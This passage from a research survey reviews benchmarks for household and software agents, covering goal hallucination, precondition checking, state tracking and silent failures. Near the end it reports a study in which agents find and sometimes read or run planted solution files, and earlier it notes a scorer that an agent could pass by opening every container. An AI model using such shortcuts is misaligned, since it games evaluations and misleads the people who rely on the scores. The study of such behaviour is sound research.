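| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no task-specific training | 37.8 | 85.4 |
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | 65.4 | 99.6 |
| SingaX (second place) | 64.5 | 86.2 |
| CtrlAct (third place) | 48.2 | 83.2 |
| nju-lamda12 (prize for the most innovative approach) | 57.9 | 85.0 |

Without special preparation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about as well as the best models had on the 2024 tasks. The team AxisTilted2 did far better on VirtualHome with a model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that it had trained for the benchmark. The team had a frontier model draft answers, ran the official evaluator on them, and returned the error messages to the model for up to eight rounds of revision. It then trained smaller models on the answers that passed. SingaX didn't train any models.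 It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn the evaluator's error logs into rules for the prompt, and chose among answers from three families of models.

Both teams thus used the evaluator to learn what it rewards. According to Bao and colleagues, a recurring theme among the top entries was that frontier models already have the general knowledge but fail because the way people talk doesn't match what simulators require. If so, much of the gain from 38% to 65% probably comes from learning the annotators' conventions. That is useful to anyone who has to work with this simulator, but it gives less reason to expect that the trained model would understand a new person's instructions better, since that person may follow other conventions.

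CtrlAct found one such convention in verbs. "Wash clothes" can describe an activity, which is complete once the agent has washed for a while, or imply a result, which requires the clothes to come out clean. The phrase alone doesn't show which one the speaker wants. CtrlAct added rules to the prompt that map such wordings to the benchmark's goal categories, and reported fewer misreadings.

Repeated sampling can help weak models. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026), two 7-billion-parameter models answered each VirtualHome instruction five times. A program discarded malformed answers, treated goals with the same predicates in a different order as identical, and kept the most common goal. F1 rose from 21.4% to 34.3% for OpenPangu-7B and from 24.2% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. If most of the five answers include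 open(freezer), the vote will keep it.

*Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026* announces another competition, at a computer-vision conference, with the same four modules. It lists the original 338 VirtualHome and 100 BEHAVIOR tasks. These tasks are now public, so a high score on them could partly reflect training on the answers. For this reason, the NeurIPS organisers used a hidden set for their final scores.

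### Instructions that don't fit the scene

So far, every instruction had a correct goal. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, took the goal-interpretation prompts and set the instruction and the scene at odds. They made 2,574 prompts and tested 12 models, the newest of which date from spring 2025. They edited the prompts in four ways, which would look like this in the mug kitchen:

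- Distractor injection adds objects to the instruction that aren't in the scene and don't matter to the task, as in "put a clean mug in the cabinet next to the microwave" when there is no microwave.
- Object removal deletes something the task needs from the scene, such as mug_1.
- Synonym substitution renames the objects in the scene, so that cabinet_1 becomes cupboard_1 while the instruction still asks for a cabinet.
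- Scene–task contradiction replaces the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that the instruction stays the same but the only objects are a bed and a lamp.

Chakraborty and colleagues expect the model to produce the original goal after a distractor or a synonym, but no goal after a removal or a contradiction.

They measure hallucination with two formulas that come from research on image descriptions:

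- CHAIR: C = |hallucinated items| / |all items mentioned|
- POPE: P = |absent objects mentioned| / |absent objects asked about|

CHAIR is computed separately for objects and for states. POPE uses yes-or-no questions to check whether the model's answer mentions each object on a list of objects known to be absent.

Suppose the scene contains only bed_1 and lamp_1, and the model still answers clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, cabinet_1). It has mentioned two objects, both absent, so C = 2/2 = 100%. If the questions cover the mug, the table, the cabinet and the sink, P = 2/4 = 50%. If the model also adds switched_on(lamp_1), C falls to 2/3, or 67%, although the answer is no better, and P stays at 50%. Chakraborty and colleagues report both measures because C is sensitive to the length of the answer. Neither measures the share of prompts on which a model hallucinated.

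A state counts as hallucinated if it isn't among the states allowed for the object, as when a model gave "ARRANGED" as the goal state for a chair. This doesn't test whether the model gets the current state of the scene right, so mistaking the dirty mug for a clean one would not show up in these figures.

### How often models invented objects

The table gives object hallucination in VirtualHome for some of the models. All columns show CHAIR except the last, which shows POPE.

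| Model | Unedited | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction | Contradiction (POPE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% | 61.9% |
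| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% | 66.8% |

Most models almost never invented objects in ordinary prompts, so a benchmark with only feasible instructions would not have revealed the problem. When nothing in the scene suited the task, more than a third of the objects in GPT-4o's goals did not exist. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6.0%, so not all language models of that period failed this often. Rates were often lower in BEHAVIOR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash hallucinated no objects under full contradiction, although GPT-4o still reached 31.9%.

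Larger models mostly ignored distractors. When objects were removed, the models' responses depended on which ones were missing. If both the soap and the washing machine were removed, models tended to put the washing machine back into the goal and leave the soap out. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on which objects usually occur together.

Gemini 2.5 Flash can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, a mode called thinking. Thinking roughly doubled its rate under contradiction, from 18.4% to 36.0%, and the pattern was the same under removal. Thinking lowered the rate with distractors and synonyms. Reasoning seems to have helped when a correct goal existed and hurt when none did. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, but the reasoning of smaller models suggests how thinking could do harm. One of them noted in its reasoning that no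 television was on the list, then included it in the goal anyway, "assuming it's part of the scene, even if it's not explicitly listed".

The models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested are well behind the current frontier, so their rates aren't reliable estimates for 2026 models. The edits are still useful because they can turn any set of feasible instructions into a test of whether the model checks the scene.

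### Mentioning an object and believing in it

Both formulas count names, but a goal can name an object without the model treating that object as present. For example, one edited instruction tells the agent to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, although there is no printer. One model's goal included not touching the printer, and Chakraborty and colleagues count this as a hallucination.

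The condition is harmless, because an agent cannot touch a printer that doesn't exist, and any plan that shelves the books satisfies it. It also repeats a wish that the person expressed. If the object list were incomplete and a printer were in the corner, the condition would be what the person wanted. However, the model wrote printer.n.01_1, an identifier that appears nowhere in the scene, so a simulator could reject the goal. This is a much smaller fault than a goal that needs an absent washing machine. Scores for distractors don't separate these two faults, so they probably overstate how often models treat absent objects as present.

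Synonyms raise a similar doubt. A model that writes "bucket" when the scene lists a "pail" has understood the scene but failed to copy an identifier. The error still matters, because a program looking for bucket_1 won't find it. Some of the synonyms were also poor. GPT-4o generated them from a prompt whose example renames a dining room as a "mess hall" and changes the agent's own name from "character" to "person". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31.0% here is its highest rate in VirtualHome, above the 14.4% for contradictions, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude imagined objects.

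Removals and contradictions are better tests, because a goal such as inside(book_1, carton_1) needs the book to exist. Even then, whether the model has hallucinated depends on what it has reason to believe about the list. Under the definition of grounded reference used here, an agent may look for something it hasn't seen yet. If the prompt presents the list as everything in the house, a goal that includes an unlisted television is a hallucination. The model could reasonably infer that the television was left out by mistake if the prompt presents the list as a selection of relevant objects. In one model's reasoning, the television is not "listed as a relevant object", which suggests that the prompt allowed this second reading.

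### Room to refuse

The output format allowed models to decline impossible instructions. When asked to pick up a phone in a scene with only a stereo and a trash can, Gemini 2.0 Flash explained that the phone was not on the list and returned empty lists of goals. Other models sometimes returned empty goals without an explanation. Still, a model instructed only to translate sentences into goals may produce a goal for every sentence, including impossible ones.

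The format allowed an empty answer, but this may not have been clear to every model. Running the same prompts with and without a sentence such as "if the task is impossible, return no goals" would separate models that overlooked the missing object from models that detected it but treated an answer as required. Chakraborty and colleagues do not make that comparison, so their rates apply to one set of instructions and may not be the lowest those models could achieve.

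They tested two kinds of feedback on three smaller models. General feedback tells the model that its answer is inconsistent with the scene, while specific feedback names the objects that the scene doesn't contain. Both end by asking the model to "refine your answer". The table shows the POPE rate in VirtualHome under contradiction.

| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Specific feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
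| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

With distractors, specific feedback almost eliminated the problem. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 60.5% to zero, since it could drop the distractor and keep the rest of the goal. After a contradiction, dropping the absent objects leaves nothing useful, yet a request to refine the answer implies that a better one exists. This may partly explain why the models persisted. Still, a model that keeps including a washing machine in its goal after reading that there isn't one is not basing that goal on the scene.

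Three models that accept both text and images mentioned slightly fewer distractors when they received the scene in both forms than in only one. Qwen-VL-7B's rate was 31.8% with an image alone, 30.3% with text alone and 24.4% with both.

In a simulated world, a program can catch these errors without a better model. It can compare every identifier in the goal with the object list and reject the goal if any identifier isn't on the list. It could use the same comparison to generate the specific feedback. This check takes little compute and would catch every invented object before the agent moved.

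### The shower

A goal can be wrong even when every object in it exists in the scene. In one contradiction prompt, the instruction was to turn on the washing machine, but the scene contained a bathroom and a shower, and the model set the goal of switching on the shower. When asked to wax the dust off a vehicle in a room with a bed and a door, a model set the goal of removing dust from the bed and the door. Chakraborty and colleagues take these examples from Claude and Gemini models, which had some of the lowest hallucination rates.

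All of these goals would pass a check of identifiers. The shower is in the scene and can be on, so the simulator would carry out the action and report success, even though the person wanted clean laundry. In one sense this is worse than hallucinating the washing machine, because an action on a missing object usually fails and leaves the world unchanged.

Another reply shows that a model can report that something is missing and still choose a substitute. The instruction was to pick up a cat and rub a hand on it. The model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not fulfil the goal, then set a new goal of picking up and holding a pair of trousers. It described the scene correctly but wrongly treated some action as required.

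Chakraborty and colleagues measured how common this is by counting how many of the VirtualHome replies without hallucinations declined or returned no goal. Under contradiction, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 73.7% of these replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 43.3%, Llama 3.3 70B in 19.0% and Mistral Large in 17.3%. The remaining replies set a goal using unrelated objects that were available. For Llama 3.3 70B, these made up about four in five of the replies that look safe by the hallucination measure.

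After a removal, models declined much less often, from 2.7% of the time for Mistral Large to 20.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are harder to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues treat a complete refusal as the ideal, but they also describe a model as correct when it left missing soap out of a goal. If the soap is gone and the washing machine works, some people would want the agent to wash the clothes anyway and others would want it to wait. The agent can't tell from the scene which the user wants, but it could ask. Methods for deciding when to ask belong with the statistical checks discussed later.

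Sometimes the person would want a substitution. If the instruction asks for a mug and the kitchen has only a cup, most people would accept the cup. A model that has learned never to substitute would refuse too often, but one that substitutes freely will make bad swaps, such as turning on a shower in place of a washing machine. To choose well, the model has to know what the person wanted the washing machine for. A program that compares identifiers can't determine this, so a person or another system has to check the proposed goal against the purpose of the instruction.

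Each of these scenes lacks an object, so the problem is visible in the list of objects. In the mug kitchen with a broken sink, every object is present, and clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, cabinet_1) is still the right goal. To recognise that this goal cannot be achieved, the agent must know that washing requires a working sink.

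## Working out which actions the world allows

To avoid dead ends like the broken sink, an agent has to work out each action's preconditions before acting. Some are easy to check, such as whether the record lists the cabinet as closed. Others need a comparison, such as whether a box weighs more than the agent can lift. Some constraints, such as a rule that opening a cabinet requires a free hand, may not appear in the observation.

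### SayCan

One early approach left the judgement of what is possible to a separate component. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a method for robots that have already learned a fixed list of skills. A language model scores each skill by how well it fits as the next step of the instruction. A value function, which here estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state, supplies a second number. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

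- score(a) = p_LM(a | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | s, a)

Suppose the agent is holding a clean mug in front of the closed cabinet. With made-up numbers, the scores could be:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| put(mug_1, cabinet_1) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| open(cabinet_1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The language model scores "put" higher because the instruction mentions putting and doesn't mention the door, but opening the cabinet has the higher product. Once the cabinet is open, the chance of success for "put" might rise to 0.9, which makes its product 0.63, and the agent puts the mug in. The language model's scores don't have to add up to 1, because the method only compares products.

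SayCan needs a trained skill for everything the robot might do and a reliable estimate of each skill's chance of success. A value function trained in kitchens with working sinks may assign washing a high chance of success at a broken sink. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* also notes that the method inherits the limitations and biases of its language model, although a better language model improves the robot without any other change.

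Multiplying the two numbers can also select an action that is possible but useless. In the earlier example, the instruction is to turn on a washing machine in a room that has only a shower. Turning on the washing machine has no chance of success, so its product is 0. If the language model gives turning on the shower a score of 0.04, and that action would almost certainly succeed, its product is about 0.04 and the agent turns on the shower. To prevent this, the list would need an option such as stopping or asking, with a higher score.

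Hidden constraints cause a different problem, because the method chooses one step at a time. If opening the cabinet needs a free hand, putting the mug on the table may have the highest product of the available actions. Once the mug is there, grabbing it again could score higher than opening the cabinet, and the agent would pick it up and put it down indefinitely. A language model that took into account why the mug was on the table would give grabbing a lower score, but it would then be reasoning about preconditions, which SayCan left to the value function.

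### Weights, tools and a second agent

*OmniEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this reasoning without a value function. A 2026 revision renames the benchmark GroundAct and raises the number of models tested from nine to 15. The benchmark has 1,500 text-only scenes, mostly laboratories, offices and industrial sites, with an average of 43 objects each.

The state is a graph, G_t = (V_t, E_t, A_t). The nodes V_t are rooms, objects and agents. The edges E_t record which things are in or on others, and which objects are near enough for an agent to use. A_t holds each node's attributes, which include both yes-or-no facts and quantities such as weight and temperature. To follow the instruction "Move the heaviest cup", the agent must therefore find the cup v with the largest A_t(v, weight).

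Attributes also determine which actions are available. Every agent can move, grasp and open things, but cleaning, heating and repairing need a tool. A sponge, for example, might have a field that lists "clean" as an ability it provides. When the agent grasps the sponge, the simulator adds cleaning to its list of actions, and when the agent lets go, the simulator removes it. An agent told to clean a table therefore starts without a cleaning action and has to realise that a tool would provide one.

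The simulator rejects an attempt to lift an object heavier than the agent's limit, which can make a task impossible for one agent. Two agents can use joint commands to grab, carry and place the object together.

The tasks fall into seven categories. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three of the older models.

| Category | Example | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
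| Direct command | place the red cup on the kitchen table | 96.6 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| Attribute reasoning | move the heaviest box to storage | 77.8 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| Tool use | clean the dirty table | 80.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 |
| Compound reasoning | clean the heaviest table | 69.2 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Explicit collaboration | two named agents cooperate to move a table | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| Implicit collaboration | move the piano to the music room | 77.5 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
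| Compound collaboration | cooperatively repair the television | 32.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 |

Agents have to explore to find objects and their properties. In the two-agent tasks, one model commands both agents, so the benchmark doesn't test whether separate agents can communicate.

### How large is the drop?

The abstract of the 2026 revision gives a success rate of 29–53%, which matches only the results for compound collaboration. The 2025 version similarly describes a fall of over 60% between explicit instructions and reasoning from constraints. GPT-4o's results fall that far only between the easiest category and the hardest, from 96.6% to 32.0%. It scores 80.0% on tool use, where it also has to infer something the instruction leaves out.

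Compound collaboration is also a poor test of whether a model notices that it needs help, because its instructions contain the word "cooperatively". Comparing explicit with implicit collaboration is more informative:

| Model | Told to collaborate (%) | Not told (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5 | 91.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5 | 85.5 | −3.0 |
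| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 84.5 | −7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 77.5 | −12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0 | 63.0 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.0 | 65.4 | +9.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does almost as well without the hint. The difficulty of compound collaboration therefore probably doesn't come from a general inability to recognise when one agent isn't enough.

The 91.0% may still overstate how well the model reasons about weight. The system prompt for every two-agent task describes the joint commands and gives their order, so even in the implicit category the model has a strong hint that it may need them. In one logged task, two agents must move a 100 kg sequencing machine, and each can lift 9 kg. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in nine steps and used the joint grab the first time it tried to lift the machine. The simulator evidently allows this even though the agents' combined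 limit is 18 kg, so a model that added up the limits and declared the task impossible would fail. In this task, at least, success depends on knowing the simulator's convention that anything too heavy for one agent calls for a joint command.

### The odd results for attributes

GPT-4o, released in 2024, does better on attribute reasoning than newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (56.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.9%). A lack of computation doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's score, since it writes out long chains of reasoning before it acts and, according to the appendix, used 26 times as many tokens per task. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models plan well but struggle to connect abstract properties to physical objects. This mostly restates the result, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4o in particular does well.

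Some failures seem to come from not comparing the available objects. In one logged task, the agent had to find the heaviest black item in a rack of audio equipment. Claude Opus 4.6 took a black compressor weighing 4 kg. Qwen2.5-7B took a silver preamp weighing 3 kg, although its observation included the colours and weights of all three candidates at every turn.

Other failures may be the benchmark's fault. To show how they made the tasks, Wang and colleagues print one full scenario, set in a data recovery lab, and several of its tasks have problems:

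- One task is to open the heaviest steel server rack. Racks 1 and 2 weigh 100 kg each and rack 3 weighs 60 kg, but the scorer checks whether rack 3 is open.
- Another asks for the only rack with a red light, but two racks have one.
- A third tells the agents to open a locked cabinet with a keycard that is inside the cabinet.

The scenario's first draft described rack 3 as weighing 150 kg, so the weight was probably changed later without updating the answer. Two people reviewed each scenario, and reviewers rejected 15.9% of those that had passed the automatic checks, but these errors remained. One scenario isn't enough to estimate the benchmark's error rate, but the appendix presents it as an ordinary example, so similar errors are probably not rare.

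A wrong answer key lowers the scores of models that compare correctly, but it wouldn't by itself favour GPT-4o. The scorer could accidentally favour it, because it checks only whether rack 3 ends up open, so an agent that opens every rack passes without comparing anything. GPT-4o could gain points this way if it tends to open more containers than DeepSeek-R1. Analysing the logs could confirm or rule this out, but the appendix doesn't do so. The cause of GPT-4o's lead is therefore unknown, and the attribute scores are weak evidence about which model reads quantities better.

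Wang and colleagues also report almost no correlation between attribute reasoning and either tool use or implicit collaboration (r between −0.03 and 0.02), but this seems to hold only for capable models. Across the nine models in the 2025 version, attribute reasoning and tool use correlate at about 0.88, because the smallest models fail at nearly everything. Among the six strongest, the correlation is about −0.07.

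One plausible reason for the weak link is that, once a model can issue valid commands, tool use mostly means searching for the tool and attribute reasoning mostly means comparing numbers. The largest group of tool-use failures, 31.2%, came from not finding the tool. But errors in the answer key would also weaken the correlation, and six models are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

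### Giving the agent the whole graph

If the difficulty is finding things, a full description of the scene should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the complete graph to the prompt. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

| Category | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct command | +10.6 | +38.5 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
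| Tool use | +8.9 | +20.7 | +27.6 | +4.7 |
| Attribute reasoning | +4.8 | +7.1 | −4.1 | +13.2 |
| Implicit collaboration | −1.0 | −4.0 | −22.9 | −9.0 |

Tool use improved for all four models. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, presumably because it no longer had to search for the tool. But the same model fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on implicit collaboration, even though the graph contained the weights it needed.

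Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can't tell relevant constraints from irrelevant ones. In a long prompt, a model may well overlook the one weight that matters. Alternatively, a model without the graph has to approach objects and try things, so it may be more likely to attempt a lift and receive an error message that states the weight limit. Testing a graph trimmed to the relevant objects would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model still did badly with it, distraction would not be the main cause.

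### Training on demonstrations

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,942 successful runs in which Qwen2.5-72B had the complete graph. The smaller model's success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, from 1.8% to 45.0% on tool use, and from 0.6% to 33.5% on attribute reasoning. On implicit collaboration, it rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to fundamental limits of the architecture, but there are simpler explanations. The trained model completed only 22.5% of the tasks that told it to collaborate, so it struggled to operate two agents even when it didn't have to infer that collaboration was needed. The demonstrations may also have been unbalanced. With the complete graph, the larger model succeeded at 94.1% of direct commands and 42.5% of implicit collaboration tasks. If they drew evenly from all categories and kept only the successes,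 the training set would have contained more than twice as many direct commands as implicit collaboration tasks. Since Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 91.0% on implicit collaboration, the difficulty can't be common to all language models.

### Checking before each change

For most preconditions in these tasks, the agent had either already read the relevant information or could have looked it up. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gathers this information just before the agent changes anything.

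A write is an action that changes the state. It is action-ready if the agent's context contains the facts the write depends on and the write agrees with them. A write can fail to be action-ready because a fact is missing from the context (an incomplete failure) or because the fact is there but the write contradicts it (an overlooked failure). In the mug kitchen, calling put(mug_1, cabinet_1) without having looked at the cabinet is an incomplete failure. Making the same call after reading that the cabinet is closed is an overlooked failure.

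To estimate how common these failures are, Jiang and colleagues sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld and 30 on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps such as email and shopping. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 36.7% of the AppWorld failures as incomplete and 33.3% as overlooked. For ALFWorld, a script classed 26.7% as incomplete and 66.7% as overlooked.

The last figure is probably too high, because the script counts a failure as overlooked whenever the agent saw enough of the target objects and then didn't finish the task. This would include an agent that picked up the mug, washed it and ran out of time looking for the cabinet, even though it hadn't overlooked anything.

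ACCORD puts a second language model, the grounding agent, between the main agent and the environment. On AppWorld, it works as follows:

1. The main agent proposes a write, such as placing an order.
2. The grounding agent reads the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and picks out facts that bear on the write.
3. If something is missing, it looks it up with commands that can't change the state.
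4. It approves the write, which then runs, or blocks it and adds what it found to the main agent's context. The main agent then proposes a new action.

For example, a user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. An agent that places the order without checking the cart first buys those too.

Jiang and colleagues want the grounding agent to pass on only facts from the environment, not its own opinions. Its prompt doesn't quite follow this rule, because in an example about splitting a $120 bill among four people, the grounding agent advises the main agent to recalculate each share. If the grounding agent can't reach a conclusion, it approves the write by default.

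In the ALFWorld version, which has no approval step, the grounding agent writes a report before each action. The report covers where the main agent is, what it is carrying, what it has seen, and which places it hasn't visited. It also lists whether the main agent has observed what each word of the instruction describes. If the agent were about to put an unwashed mug in the cabinet, the grounding agent would report that the main agent is carrying a mug and has not seen a clean one. The main agent then chooses its action again.

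The table compares the percentage of tasks completed by ACCORD and by ReAct, a standard set-up in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 | 70.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 | 80.7 → 88.1 |
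| Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | not reported | 33.0 → 40.4 |

The introduction reports a gain of 16.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B on the challenge tasks, but the detailed results put it at 6.7 points. On ALFWorld, ACCORD solved eight more of the 109 tasks with each of the three models. One gain of that size could plausibly be due to chance, but three in the same direction are more convincing.

Self-Refine, a method that asks the model to criticise its own proposed action, lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 63.7% to 60.1% on the normal AppWorld tasks and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment, and more reasoning didn't supply the missing facts.

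### Which part of ACCORD helps

ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt. A survey prompt tells it to look through all the available commands before it starts, and an inspection prompt tells it to read actual content instead of guessing. Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-5-mini on AppWorld:

| Set-up | Normal (%) | Challenge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 63.7 | 42.0 |
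| with survey prompt | 61.9 | not reported |
| with inspection prompt | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| with both prompts | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| with both prompts and the grounding agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

The survey prompt did not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues argue that facts gathered at the start may be many steps back by the time the agent needs them, and that the agent can't know when gathering them which ones will matter.

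The results only partly support the paper's description of the grounding agent as the place where grounding happens, with the prompts in a supporting role. On the normal tasks, the prompts account for 8.3 of the 14.3 points gained and the grounding agent for the other 6.0. On the challenge tasks, the prompts account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points and the grounding agent for 2.2, so someone with a limited budget could get most of the benefit on hard tasks by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

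The full method takes more computation because it adds model calls and lookups before every write. By the tenth write on the normal tasks, an agent with ACCORD had made 40.2 lookups on average, compared with 24.3 for ReAct.

ACCORD also depends on being able to observe the world without changing it, which isn't always possible in a household. On ALFWorld, the grounding agent may only look around, check what the agent is carrying and examine objects. It can't open a drawer to see what is inside, because opening it changes the state. It also can't use these commands to discover an unwritten rule that opening the cabinet requires a free hand. The main agent has to try opening the cabinet and see whether the simulator rejects the action.

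## Reacting to feedback and recognising when the task is done

An agent that tries to open a cabinet finds out whether the attempt worked only if it reads the simulator's response. After each action, it has to revise its picture of the world, which is called state tracking. If b_t is the agent's picture after t steps, it can form the next one in two ways:

- by prediction: b_{t+1} = M̂(b_t, a_t)
- by correction: b_{t+1} = U(b_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

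M̂ is the agent's model of what each action does, and U is an update that also uses the new observation. Predicting with M̂ is enough as long as every action succeeds and nothing else changes the world. The agent needs the observation to detect a failed action.

Suppose the person in the mug example also wants a bowl put away. The agent has grabbed and washed the mug, but the cabinet door hits something and swings shut. If the agent relies only on its predictions, its picture of the kitchen diverges from the true state as follows.

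| Call | Simulator's response | True state afterwards | Agent's picture afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open(cabinet_1) | rejected, the door is blocked | cabinet closed, mug in hand | cabinet open, mug in hand |
| put(mug_1, cabinet_1) | rejected, the cabinet is closed | unchanged | mug in the cabinet, hand empty |
| grab(bowl_1) | rejected, the hand is full | unchanged | bowl in hand |
| put(bowl_1, cabinet_1) | rejected, the agent isn't holding the bowl | unchanged | mug and bowl in the cabinet |

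The agent then reports that it has put both things away. Each later call made sense given what the agent believed, but failed because the door was blocked. The record still listed the cabinet as closed after the first failure, so the agent could have prevented the later failures by reading that one field.

### Failures with and without an error message

Language models make similar mistakes when they write household plans. *SIMMER* (2026) lists attempts to open a refrigerator that is already open, pour from an empty container, and take an object from a place where it no longer is. Models also tried to grab an egg while holding a bowl.

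Models often recover when the simulator rejects an action, though. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes agents that tried to place an object in an occupied space, or to pick one up with a full hand, and then replanned without human help. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), an agent could not slice some bread, so a second component worked out that the bread was not on a surface and suggested a correction. Agents may find it harder to notice when an action runs but has the wrong result. In another run from the same paper, the agent put a book in the wrong place and didn't notice.

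These are individual observations, but *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures rates in a test on office software. In one scenario, an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. It clicks on the next colleague's name, but the page doesn't change. If the agent assumes that the click worked, it sends one person's password to another.

To create such cases, Zhang and colleagues recorded agents doing messaging tasks and found the steps at which they switched to another person. They replaced the observation after the switch with the one before it, so the last action appeared to have had no effect. The observation is a text description of the page's elements, so a model doesn't have to interpret a picture. Each model receives this fixed situation and replies once. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gives the reply 2 points if it recognises the failure and adapts,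 1 point if it acts suitably without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. The hallucination rate is the share of replies with 0 points.

The benchmark also includes histories in which the environment had explicitly reported an error. The table compares hallucination rates for six of the models.

| Model | Last action had no effect (%) | Environment reported an error (%) |
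| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4 | 37.7 |

Of the 13 models in the full results, all from 2024 and 2025, 11 did better when the environment had reported an error. This fits the idea that models miss silent failures more often, but the two sets of cases come from different software and have different scoring rules. The rates are also approximate, because o4-mini agreed with human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample of 160 replies. An agent that repeats its last action without comment gets 1 point, whether it noticed the failure or just lost its place.

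A simulator can easily give more useful feedback. An agent has a better chance of reacting well to a failed action if the simulator returns "open failed: the door is blocked" than if it returns an unchanged record of 40 objects.

### Planted solutions

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information that they weren't looking for. They planted complete solutions in three software environments. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real code), the solution was in a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command, documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

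A run counts as a discovery if the file or command appears in the output the agent receives. It counts as an interaction if the agent then refers to the solution in a command, for example to read or run it. Engländer and colleagues gave each model ten attempts per task. If c of n attempts at a task include an interaction, the estimated chance of at least one interaction in k attempts is:

- 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

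C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If two of ten attempts include an interaction, the chance of choosing at least one of those two is 20% with one attempt and 78% with five. Interaction@k is this chance averaged over all tasks. The table shows the rates for a single attempt.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: found / used (%) | SWE-Bench: found / used (%) | AppWorld: found / used (%) |
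| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

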